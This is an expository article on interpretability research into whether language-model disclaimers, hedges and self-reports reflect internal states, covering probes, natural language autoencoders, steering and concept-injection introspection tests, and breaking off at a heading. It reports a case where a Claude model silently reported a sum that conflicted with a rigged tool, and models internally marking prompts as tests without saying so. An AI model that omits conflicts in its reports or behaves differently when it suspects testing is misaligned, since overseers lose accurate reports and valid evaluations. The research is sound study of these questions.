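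An internal signal may also work in one model but not in another. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi, 2026) tested how readily four models gave way to contrary evidence on 12 health-science claims. Clearly false claims hardly ever persuaded any of them. On the other claims, the internal measure associated with giving way was poorly calibrated confidence for a Qwen model and a change in uncertainty for a Llama model.

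### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only the distinction it was trained on. If that distinction is "real or invented", the probe will not show that the model represents bixonimania as, say, a misspelling. Natural language autoencoders avoid this limit by describing an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models and describe the work in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

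The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The result is usually given as the fraction of variance explained:

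FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstruction goal does not require the English to be readable or accurate. The readability comes from an earlier stage, which trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and from a penalty for moving too far from that style.

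In a case study of a missing disclaimer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. The researchers concluded that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to mislead. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model confirmed that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

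The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. If a description of a model's state after "Is bixonimania real?" repeatedly mentioned fictitious diseases, that would be worth investigating, but a date or journal name in it would be unreliable.

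*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) investigated where written descriptions of a model's activations get their content. It tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning, on facts such as a country's currency. When Llama 3 described its own activations, Patchscopes averaged 38% accuracy and Latent Interpretation Tuning averaged 64%. Llama 3 also reached 64% when it saw only the original text. High scores on this test therefore do not show that a method has read anything from inside the model beyond its input.

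The researchers then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained one model on their biographies. A describer without this training got none of the facts right from that model's activations. When the describer had learned about the invented people and the model under study had not, the describer still answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the type of fact. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since each type had at most ten possible answers, but the invented answers had to come from the describer.

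Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, but the same concern applies to them. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model under study, so it starts with the same information about bixonimania. It might detect the name in an activation and add "hoax" from its own weights, even if the original model wasn't using that information. Researchers could test for this by training the original model, but not the verbalizer, on text about an invented disease.

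Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself, because good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. A shelf mark likewise leads a librarian to the right book without describing its contents. If a description contained the name "bixonimania", a reconstructor that had learned about the hoax might rebuild the activation well from the name alone. A successful description could therefore omit the word "hoax" even though the activation contained that information.

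The objection also applies to Anthropic's evidence that Claude can represent a conversation as a test without saying so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that encodes only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. Similarly, a state described as "the disease is fictitious" might encode only that the name is odd.

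Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, and in one of them, steering the model with an edited description changed its behaviour about half the time. Such checks make it likely that the descriptions pick up something that affects the model's behaviour, but they don't establish whether the English words describe it accurately.

### What a model is ready to say

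A probe may find information that never influences what the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a method restricted to what a model could put into words. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this to the brain activity that people can describe, as opposed to the activity that adjusts their posture.

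The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change. If researchers nudge an activation in a middle layer, the last layer's activations shift slightly at that token and at all later ones. They calculate these shifts for 1,000 texts and average them into a matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own mapping from last-layer activations to a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later, across many contexts.

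When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the words read from its internal states included "halfway" and "done", which it did not write. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared even though the model did not write that it might be in a test. The researchers also found that a model playing a character other than Claude showed signs of internally marking its answers as fictional. If a chatbot writing as a wellness blogger showed the same signs when it recommended screen breaks for bixonimania, that would suggest that the model's own representation differed from the blogger's claim.

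Unless researchers extend it, the lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, which may include "fake" but not "absent from the official lists". Its design also biases its readings towards agreement with the text. In the last layers, it mostly shows the word the model is about to write, so finding "fake" there just before the model writes "fake" adds no evidence. Finding "fake" in a middle layer while the model was stating a prevalence of one in 90,000 would be more informative, but even that could come from a habit of adding a stock warning at the end of medical answers.

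### When the reading takes place

Suppose a model gives that prevalence and the user then asks, "Did you know that it was made up?" The model answers yes, and a probe at the end of the question also indicates that the disease is invented. Both results may come from the words "made up" in the question.

Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier state. In his example, a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. Researchers can repeat the game with all randomness switched off until the final answer, so the model reaches the last question in the same state each time. If it then answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it cannot have chosen either number earlier in the game.

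Shkolnikov raises this objection to an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who interrupted a guessing game at different points to ask for the secret. They treated each answer as the model's belief at that moment and reported that the belief drifted. But every question added new text, so the answers show what the model favoured after reading it. Shkolnikov does not deny that models can hold such states, and he cites work on activations as better evidence for them.

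Researchers can get around the problem by reading activations at the right token. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so a later question cannot change them. For the chatbot that gave a prevalence, researchers would read the activations at the end of that claim, before the user asked anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used timing in this way when they compared the descriptions before the misreported sum with those at the sum.

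A negative reading at the earlier token would not prove that the model lacked information about the hoax. The model may have learned about the hoax in training but represent it in its activations only when a question prompts it, much as a person may not think about the capital of Peru until someone asks. Unlike the secret number, this information would be in the weights throughout and would be the same in every conversation. The objection is therefore stronger against "I suspected a hoax when I wrote that" than against "bixonimania is not a real disorder", which does not describe what the model represented earlier.

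### A probe for invented disorders

To be useful here, a probe has to separate invented diseases from unfamiliar ones. Researchers could do this with four groups of names:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real | measles | a metabolic disease with a handful of known patients |
| Invented | dragon pox, from the Harry Potter books | a name coined for the test |

A probe trained only on measles and newly coined names could score perfectly by detecting familiarity. Such a probe would get dragon pox and the rare metabolic disease wrong. If a probe classified all four groups correctly, did better than a classifier that saw only the wording, and still worked on sentences containing "not", neither familiarity nor phrasing would explain its success. Adding former diagnoses and conditions that appear in no manual would test whether the probe detects invention or only absence from the manuals.

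Until then, the probe's reading for bixonimania would mean little. If the probe indicated that the disease was invented while the model called it rare but real, the model would have information that its answer did not reflect. This would not prove that the model was lying, because it might be playing a character or following the preprint in its prompt. If the model denied that the disease was real and the probe also indicated that it was invented, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation for the denial.

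Liu and colleagues note that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the property the probe detects, and a failed one does not show that the model lacks or ignores it. Activations hold a great deal of information at once, including the number of characters in a line of text, and most of it has little to do with any particular word that follows. Training a probe also selects the combination of activations that best separates the groups being compared, whether or not any later layer of the model combines them in that way.

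Two models could therefore give identical probe readings and write the same denial, even if later layers use the information about the hoax in only one of them and the other writes such denials regardless. The two would behave differently only if that information were changed and everything else stayed the same.

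## Changing internal states to see whether disclaimers appear or vanish

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the model's activations as it runs and compare its answer with the one it writes without the change.

### A direction from two averages

Most of these experiments steer with a difference-of-means direction. Researchers sort a model's answers into two groups, such as those with and without a disclaimer, and average the activations h for each group at one layer:

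v = mean(h | disclaimer) − mean(h | no disclaimer)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the two groups' averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v, the first average minus the second, would be (2, 0). Adding v to a typical activation from the second group would move it to where the first group lies, and subtracting v would do the reverse. Researchers vary the size of the shift by multiplying v by a number α, which gives h + αv.

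Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and v includes every average difference between the groups. If disclaimers mostly follow questions about feelings, v will partly encode the topic of feelings. The push may also have an effect simply because it disturbs the model. Researchers check for this by applying a push of the same size in a random direction.

### "I am just an AI"

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied disclaimers about the speaker in eight pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and the instruct model its developer had post-trained from it. Maczan ran the instruct models both with their chat template and with the prompt as plain text. Because the weights are the same in both runs, the difference between them shows the effect of the template.

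Ten prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, for example by describing what happens computationally as they answer. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each answer denied the model's inner experience or abilities or described them as limited, and whether it claimed experience with phrases such as "I feel". Its marks for disclaimers matched Maczan's on all 87 answers he checked by hand.

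| | Base model | Instruct model, no template | Instruct model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

In all eight instruct models, the template made disclaimers more common and claims of experience rarer. With the template, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings when asked what it feels like to be itself. Without the template, it wrote about "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

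Maczan concludes that neither kind of self-description should count literally as evidence about a model's nature. His results are a good reason not to treat one answer as a fixed fact about the weights. But a disclaimer that appears only in some settings can still come from an internal state that matches it. A doctor may say "I'm not a specialist" in her clinic and never at dinner, but she says it because she knows she isn't one. Removing the template may also change whose voice the model writes in, since the model may continue a bare question as a story or poem about an AI.

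In three of the instruct models, Maczan computed a disclaimer direction at the middle layer and added or subtracted it at every generated token, with α = 2. The disclaimer rates were:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
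| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction to a model without the template therefore produced at least as many disclaimers as the template did.

A random direction of the same length had little effect on Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, it cut the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction cut it by only 10, so the smaller fall is not evidence that the disclaimer direction matters. The rise from 40% to 70% is better evidence, because the random direction lowered the rate. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for the result. Repeating the test with many random directions would show whether this one was unusual.

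The steering also worked only within a limited range. At α = 1 it barely changed the disclaimer rate, at α = 3 it made 15% of answers incoherent, and at α = 6 all of them. Maczan computed the direction from the same prompts he used to test it, so it may work less well on other questions.

Subtracting the disclaimer direction mostly did not make the models claim experience more often. If the direction encoded "I have no feelings", we would expect subtracting it to make such claims more common. The result suggests that the direction controls whether the model disclaims, without changing what the model represents about feelings. This is weak evidence, though, because something else in the model could have kept the claims rare.

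### Sounding unsure and being unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, separated how unsure an answer sounds from how unsure the model is about what to answer. They call the first verbal uncertainty and define it by its effect on a listener:

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener would give to claim P after hearing answer U to question C. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, Ji and colleagues had another language model score the answers.

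They call the second semantic uncertainty. To estimate it, they asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

If ten answers all say that bixonimania is a hoax, even in different words, the entropy is 0. If five say it is a hoax and five say it is a rare disease, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69.

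If hedges were based on this uncertainty, the two measures should rise and fall together. For Llama 3.1 8B, they correlated at 0.59 on the question set TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had higher correlations of 0.71, 0.49 and 0.59, respectively.

The figure of 0.05 probably overstates the mismatch. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very unsure, but its semantic entropy is low because all its answers mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the measure, since such a model is handling its ignorance correctly. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 42.8% of the PopQA questions, so many of its responses may have been like this.

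Ji and colleagues computed a direction for verbal uncertainty by taking the average activation for questions the model answered with hedges and subtracting the average for questions it answered in a confident tone. They read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Adding the direction made Llama, Mistral and Qwen models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets.

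Ji and colleagues then used the direction to bring the hedges into line with semantic uncertainty. When a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they added the direction with a strength that depended on the gap between the two measures:

α = SU − VU, but never below 0 or above a fixed maximum

Here SU is the semantic uncertainty, rescaled to be comparable with VU. Across four models, the intervention cut confident wrong answers by an average of 29.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all answers, but correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

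Random pushes of the same strength also helped. The shares of confident wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Question set | No steering | Random direction | Verbal uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, merely disturbing the flagged answers produced about three quarters of the improvement. On the other two datasets, the direction itself accounted for most of the improvement.

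Ji and colleagues used their own measurements to set the strength of the push. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can make a model's hedges follow its uncertainty more closely, and that the wording of an answer can change independently of that uncertainty. A model could write "I am not certain whether bixonimania is real" because something had activated this direction, even if the model would give the same answer every time it was asked.

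Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found internal features more closely linked to what the model has reason to be unsure about. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which logic determines how sure it should be. For instance, one story says that a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story then rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box.

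Qwen consistently expressed certainty when the story settled the question. When the story didn't settle it, Qwen still wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it was completing a sentence, 27% if it could answer "I don't know", and 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which break down a layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 20 features that were more active in the open stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". Boosting these features 2.5-fold corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences. Suppressing them in correct answers reduced expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty or interfering with random features changed nothing. The researchers conclude that Qwen sounds certain unless a small group of features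 overrides this default.

The effect on "might" is unsurprising because the researchers selected the features partly for producing such words, so the results for other kinds of answer are more informative. Boosting the features threefold turned 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. The features therefore affect more than one phrase, as an internal representation of uncertainty should, but they don't control every way of expressing it. Boosting them could also add an unnecessary hedge, as when Qwen changed "can" to "could" in answering whether someone could start a fire using kindling. The study covers one small model with its reasoning stage switched off.

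### Detecting an invented name and refusing to answer

The experiments closest to the bixonimania case use questions about things that do not exist. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions, 50 about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onward, a probe on its activations separated invented from real perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

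Galeone and colleagues then asked whether the same direction both detects invented names and makes the model refuse. They built both directions from the weights that turn the last activations into word probabilities. For the refusal direction, they took the average weights for words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". For the detection direction, they contrasted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris". They checked that the detection direction also separated invented from real names almost perfectly.

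The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A difference-of-means direction built from activations for invented and real names had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

One possible reason is that another process dominated the output. After the question about Norlandia, the model's last layers predicted "Nor", the start of the name, with about 99% probability. Removing the detection direction from the activation barely changed this prediction.

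Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler questions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". The model mistakenly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle between a model's detection and control directions does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, so a wide angle may not explain why a model fails to act on what it detects. Llama 3.2 1B refused all the questions about invented things, although its detection and control directions were nearly perpendicular. The researchers could easily steer the format of Gemma's output, yet separately built detection and control directions for format were nearly perpendicular too. There is also no single detection direction from which to measure the angle. Gemma's two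 detection directions both separated invented from real names almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

Some of the study's results also weaken the claim that control failed. In a small test with 20 invented names, the detection direction alone raised refusals from 12 to 17, and the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 16. The cosine was similar in four models, between 0.12 and 0.20, but Galeone and colleagues used the same word lists for all of them, which may explain some of the similarity.

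The perfect detection is less impressive because the names were clearly invented, so a model could separate "Norlandia" from "France" by familiarity alone. Gemma's activations also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that they track how familiar a name is. "Bixonimania" sounds odd, but so do many real diseases. All the models had between 1 and 9 billion weights, and the largest, Gemma 2 9B, resisted the steering that had worked on the 2B version.

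*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a familiarity direction failed to predict which unfamiliar names a model would refuse to discuss, but steering strongly enough along that direction raised refusals to their maximum. The paper concludes that a direction can have a causal effect on a behavior even when it doesn't correlate with it. In the Polish version of the test, random directions of equal length never produced a refusal, and at the strengths where familiarity steering worked best, the random directions turned every answer into nonsense.

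### Pushing harder than the model ever does

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a switch of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features much as a transcoder splits up a layer's computation. One feature was active for unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and another was active for known names.

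Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Ferrando and colleagues had found both features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals.

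The original steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations, which may have forced the model into states it never reaches on its own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and then tested smaller changes. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature again made non-answers much more common. Non-answers included expressions of uncertainty, claims of inability, and statements that the subject did not exist or the question was mistaken, so the measure combines hedges with disclaimers about the world.

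For the smaller changes, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown things. They copied the feature's value from the unknown one into the known one and calculated:

share transferred = rise in non-answers after copying / normal difference in non-answers

For example, suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known things and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the first figure to 15%, the feature has transferred 5 of the 50 percentage points, or a tenth of the difference. The features that Ferrando and colleagues published transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The test could detect larger effects, since a separate direction for refusing instructions had a larger effect at natural values.

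Difference-of-means directions for known and unknown names gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value had a strong effect but removing it had a weak one. Gemma showed roughly the opposite pattern. A model may carry the same information in several places, so removing one copy would change little.

Research on larger models has been inconclusive. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. But according to Che and Li's summary of the study, steering that feature alone did not improve the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

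### Denials of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used steering to investigate the disclaimer "I have no feelings". They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into the process, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. During each trial they suppressed or amplified several sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

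The model said that it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with these features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues had expected the opposite if the claims of consciousness were roleplay. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that models may be roleplaying their denials. Under the same steering, the model scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. That difference alone doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so.

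After ordinary prompts, including one about consciousness as a concept, the model never claimed experience at either setting. Berg and colleagues argue from this that the steering did more than switch off a trained denial. But the same result counts against extending their conclusion to ordinary denials. If these features maintained a false denial in everyday conversations, suppressing them should have produced at least some claims of experience.

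Steering may also have shifted the model towards "yes" in general. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* examined how steering changes yes-or-no answers in 14 open-weight models. It traced the changes to how confident a model already was in its "yes" or "no" for a given prompt. An invented example shows how this could explain Berg and colleagues' pattern. Suppose suppression adds 2.4 to the logit of "yes" and amplification subtracts 2.4:

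| Probability of "yes" without steering | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 96% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The first row reproduces the published rates. In the second, the same push would probably produce no claims in 50 trials. A fair check would use the same self-focusing prompt, followed by unrelated questions on which the unsteered model is about equally undecided. If suppressing the features also produced more "yes" answers to those questions, the effect would have little to do with consciousness.

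Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also be imitating human accounts of inner life without internally representing the imitation as roleplay. In that case, suppressing roleplay features would not remove its claims of inner life. The researchers also cannot rule out that steering partly undid the model's training to deny consciousness.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' denials of sentience contradict their internal beliefs, without steering the models. They put more than 100 questions about consciousness and experience to Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion weights. The models consistently denied being sentient, and three kinds of classifier trained to read beliefs from activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. These classifiers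 are probes and can fail as other probes do, but the result does not support the idea that ordinary denials hide a contrary belief.

### A direction for disclaiming is not a belief

The disclaimer direction and the verbal uncertainty direction are genuine representations, because they are present in the models' activations and changing them alters answers to many different questions. But they represent a style of speaking. Ji and colleagues' direction makes an answer sound unsure whatever the question is about, and Maczan's makes a model more likely to add "I'm just an AI".

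Suppose researchers found a similar direction for denying that diseases are real. Adding it might make the model write "bixonimania is not a real disorder", but it might equally make the model write "rubella is not a real disorder". Researchers could detect the first sentence's internal cause with a probe and control it by steering. The model would still merely emit the sentence, because no internal state representing that bixonimania is invented would have helped cause it.

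Familiarity directions correspond more closely to the content of a disclaimer. If a model represents a name as unfamiliar, that strongly supports the statement "I don't recognise bixonimania", but not the claim that someone made the name up.

Register and content are hardest to separate in the disclaimer "I am an AI, not a doctor". Speaking in the register of an AI assistant may involve representing the speaker as an AI, which is also the first half of the disclaimer's content. Researchers could test this by adding or removing the disclaimer direction and asking the model what it had for breakfast. If the direction carried only a habit of disclaiming, removing it should not make the model claim to have eaten.

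### Changing only the status of the disease

None of these experiments changed whether a model represents a disorder as real or invented while leaving everything else alone. To do that, researchers would first need pairs of real and invented diseases that the model knows equally well. They could then compute a status direction v from the difference between the average activations for the real and the invented names. Next, they would remove any overlap with the disclaimer direction:

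v′ = v − (v · d)d

Here d is the disclaimer direction, scaled to length 1. Moving an activation along v′ does not change its position along d. The researchers would remove the overlap with familiarity in a similar way.

To avoid an unnatural push, they could use Che and Li's approach and set the activation to a value q that occurs for real diseases. With v′ also scaled to length 1, the change is:

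h′ = h + (q − v′ · h)v′

Researchers would give "bixonimania" the internal value of a real disease, changing only the word's last token, before the model begins to answer. If the model denies that bixonimania exists because it represents the disease as invented, this change should make the denial less likely, and giving rubella the value of an invented disease should make the model more likely to deny that rubella exists.

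The denial alone would not be enough, because v′ might still carry familiarity or register. Other answers could tell these apart. They include answers about dragon pox, which is invented but familiar, and about whether a clinic should buy the bixonimania detector:

| What v′ actually carries | Denial that bixonimania is real | Denial that dragon pox is real | Advice against buying the detector | "I am an AI, not a doctor" |
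|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease is real | less likely | less likely | less likely | unchanged |
| Whether the name is familiar | less likely | unchanged | less likely | unchanged |
| A disclaiming register | less likely | less likely | unchanged | less likely |

The researchers would change the activation for dragon pox in the same way and ask for the advice in one word, so that a written denial could not influence it.

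An unchanged denial would be harder to interpret than a changed one. The model might represent the disease's status at several layers or tokens, and the copies the researchers hadn't changed could still produce the denial. If a web search had put the headline "fake disease" into the conversation, the model could also get the information from those words, so the researchers would have to switch off search or change the activations there as well. They could instead replace the whole activation for "bixonimania" with that of a real disease, but then the model might just answer a question about the other disease.

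## Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states

Disclaimers such as "I am not certain" and "I have no feelings" describe the model itself, so an experiment can test them by changing one of the model's internal states and then asking the model about it. Changing how the model represents bixonimania would instead test a disclaimer about the world.

### Four criteria for introspection

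Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
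- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it says so, instead of turning the state directly into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model describes its architecture correctly, but it may do so only because training taught it to, without inspecting that architecture. The description is then ungrounded. The disclaimer "I am an AI, not a doctor" can be true and ungrounded in the same way.

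Internality rules out a different shortcut, in which a model infers its internal state from text it has already written. For example, if a chatbot has just written three hedged paragraphs about bixonimania and a user asks how sure it is, it could answer "not very" by reading its own hedges, as any other reader could.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it can begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the push then supplies "love". The answer depends on the injected state, but the model need not have registered that state before the last word. Lindsey instead asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing it towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so the model needs some further step to give that answer. He accepts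 that this is only indirect evidence of such a representation.

A hedge may be useful to a reader without meeting the fourth criterion. If low confidence in the answer directly causes the model to write "I am not certain whether bixonimania is real", the hedge is useful to someone with sore eyes, whether or not the model also represents itself as unsure. That person can learn nothing about the model's confidence in this answer from a hedge that fails the grounding criterion.

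### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine of the company's Claude models with a form of steering that he calls concept injection:

1. He chose 50 words at random and recorded each model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word.
2. From the activations for each word he subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector for that concept.
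3. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.
4. He added the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the answer.
5. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

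Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the test, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, none of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. These rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.60 for detection alone, because when a trial with an injection is paired with one without, either only the injected trial has a "yes" or the two tie, and a tie counts as half.

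The models failed most trials, and some failures resemble a disclaimer that contradicts the model's state. When "ocean" was injected, one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where it didn't belong, and only then reported an injected thought. That report fails the internality criterion because the model could have relied on reading the stray word in its own output. At high strengths, the models wrote about the concept without reporting it, or produced nonsense.

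Steering can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This counts against a general bias toward "yes" if the model was about as undecided on those questions as on the one about injected thoughts. He also tried a prompt that let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

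The successful answers often include details that these tests can't verify. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment supports the claim that a thought about constellations was present, but not the description of how the thought appeared.

Post-training also affected the results. Models that had only been pretrained reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected at least as often as they correctly identified real injections. Some variants that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals also gave many false positives. How readily a model says "yes" can therefore change separately from how well it detects injected thoughts, much as the chat template can change how a model describes itself without changing its weights.

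### "I didn't mean to say that"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also tests a disclaimer that a chatbot might write in ordinary use. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident.

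This denial is correct, and a model could reach it in two ways. It could work out from scratch that "bread" was an unlikely answer to the sentence, or it could use earlier activations that carried information about what it was going to say. To test the second possibility, the researchers injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the answer. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for choosing it.

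The visible conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the disclaimer "that was an accident" depended partly on earlier activations. This is good evidence that one kind of statement a model makes about itself is grounded in its internal states. But the reasons the model gave for why "bread" came to mind could not have been true, because the researchers had put it there, and this is a reason to be cautious about everything else in such an answer.

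### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

In the basic injection experiment, a "yes" may mean only that something about the trial was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials that manipulated the prompt instead of the activations, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with X". They used open-weight models because outsiders cannot change Claude's activations.

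When the only options were an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B performed like Claude, raising few false alarms and detecting a fair number of injected thoughts. But they also classified some of the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues then added a third option for manipulated text. With this option, Llama performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen2.5 72B reported almost nothing in the first version and could not distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated text in the second.

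The confusion shows that these models could not tell where a disturbance came from. It is weaker evidence that they failed to detect an internal state. A prompt about being obsessed with oceans also changes the activations, so the models may have detected a real change but misidentified its cause.

Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection requires a separate, second-order process that takes another of the model's computations as its subject. A model uses its activations even when it labels a film review "positive", and nobody calls that introspection. Better experiments of this kind would not remove the objection, because answers alone cannot show that a second-order process exists. Researchers also have to find it inside the model.

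### A gate and a router

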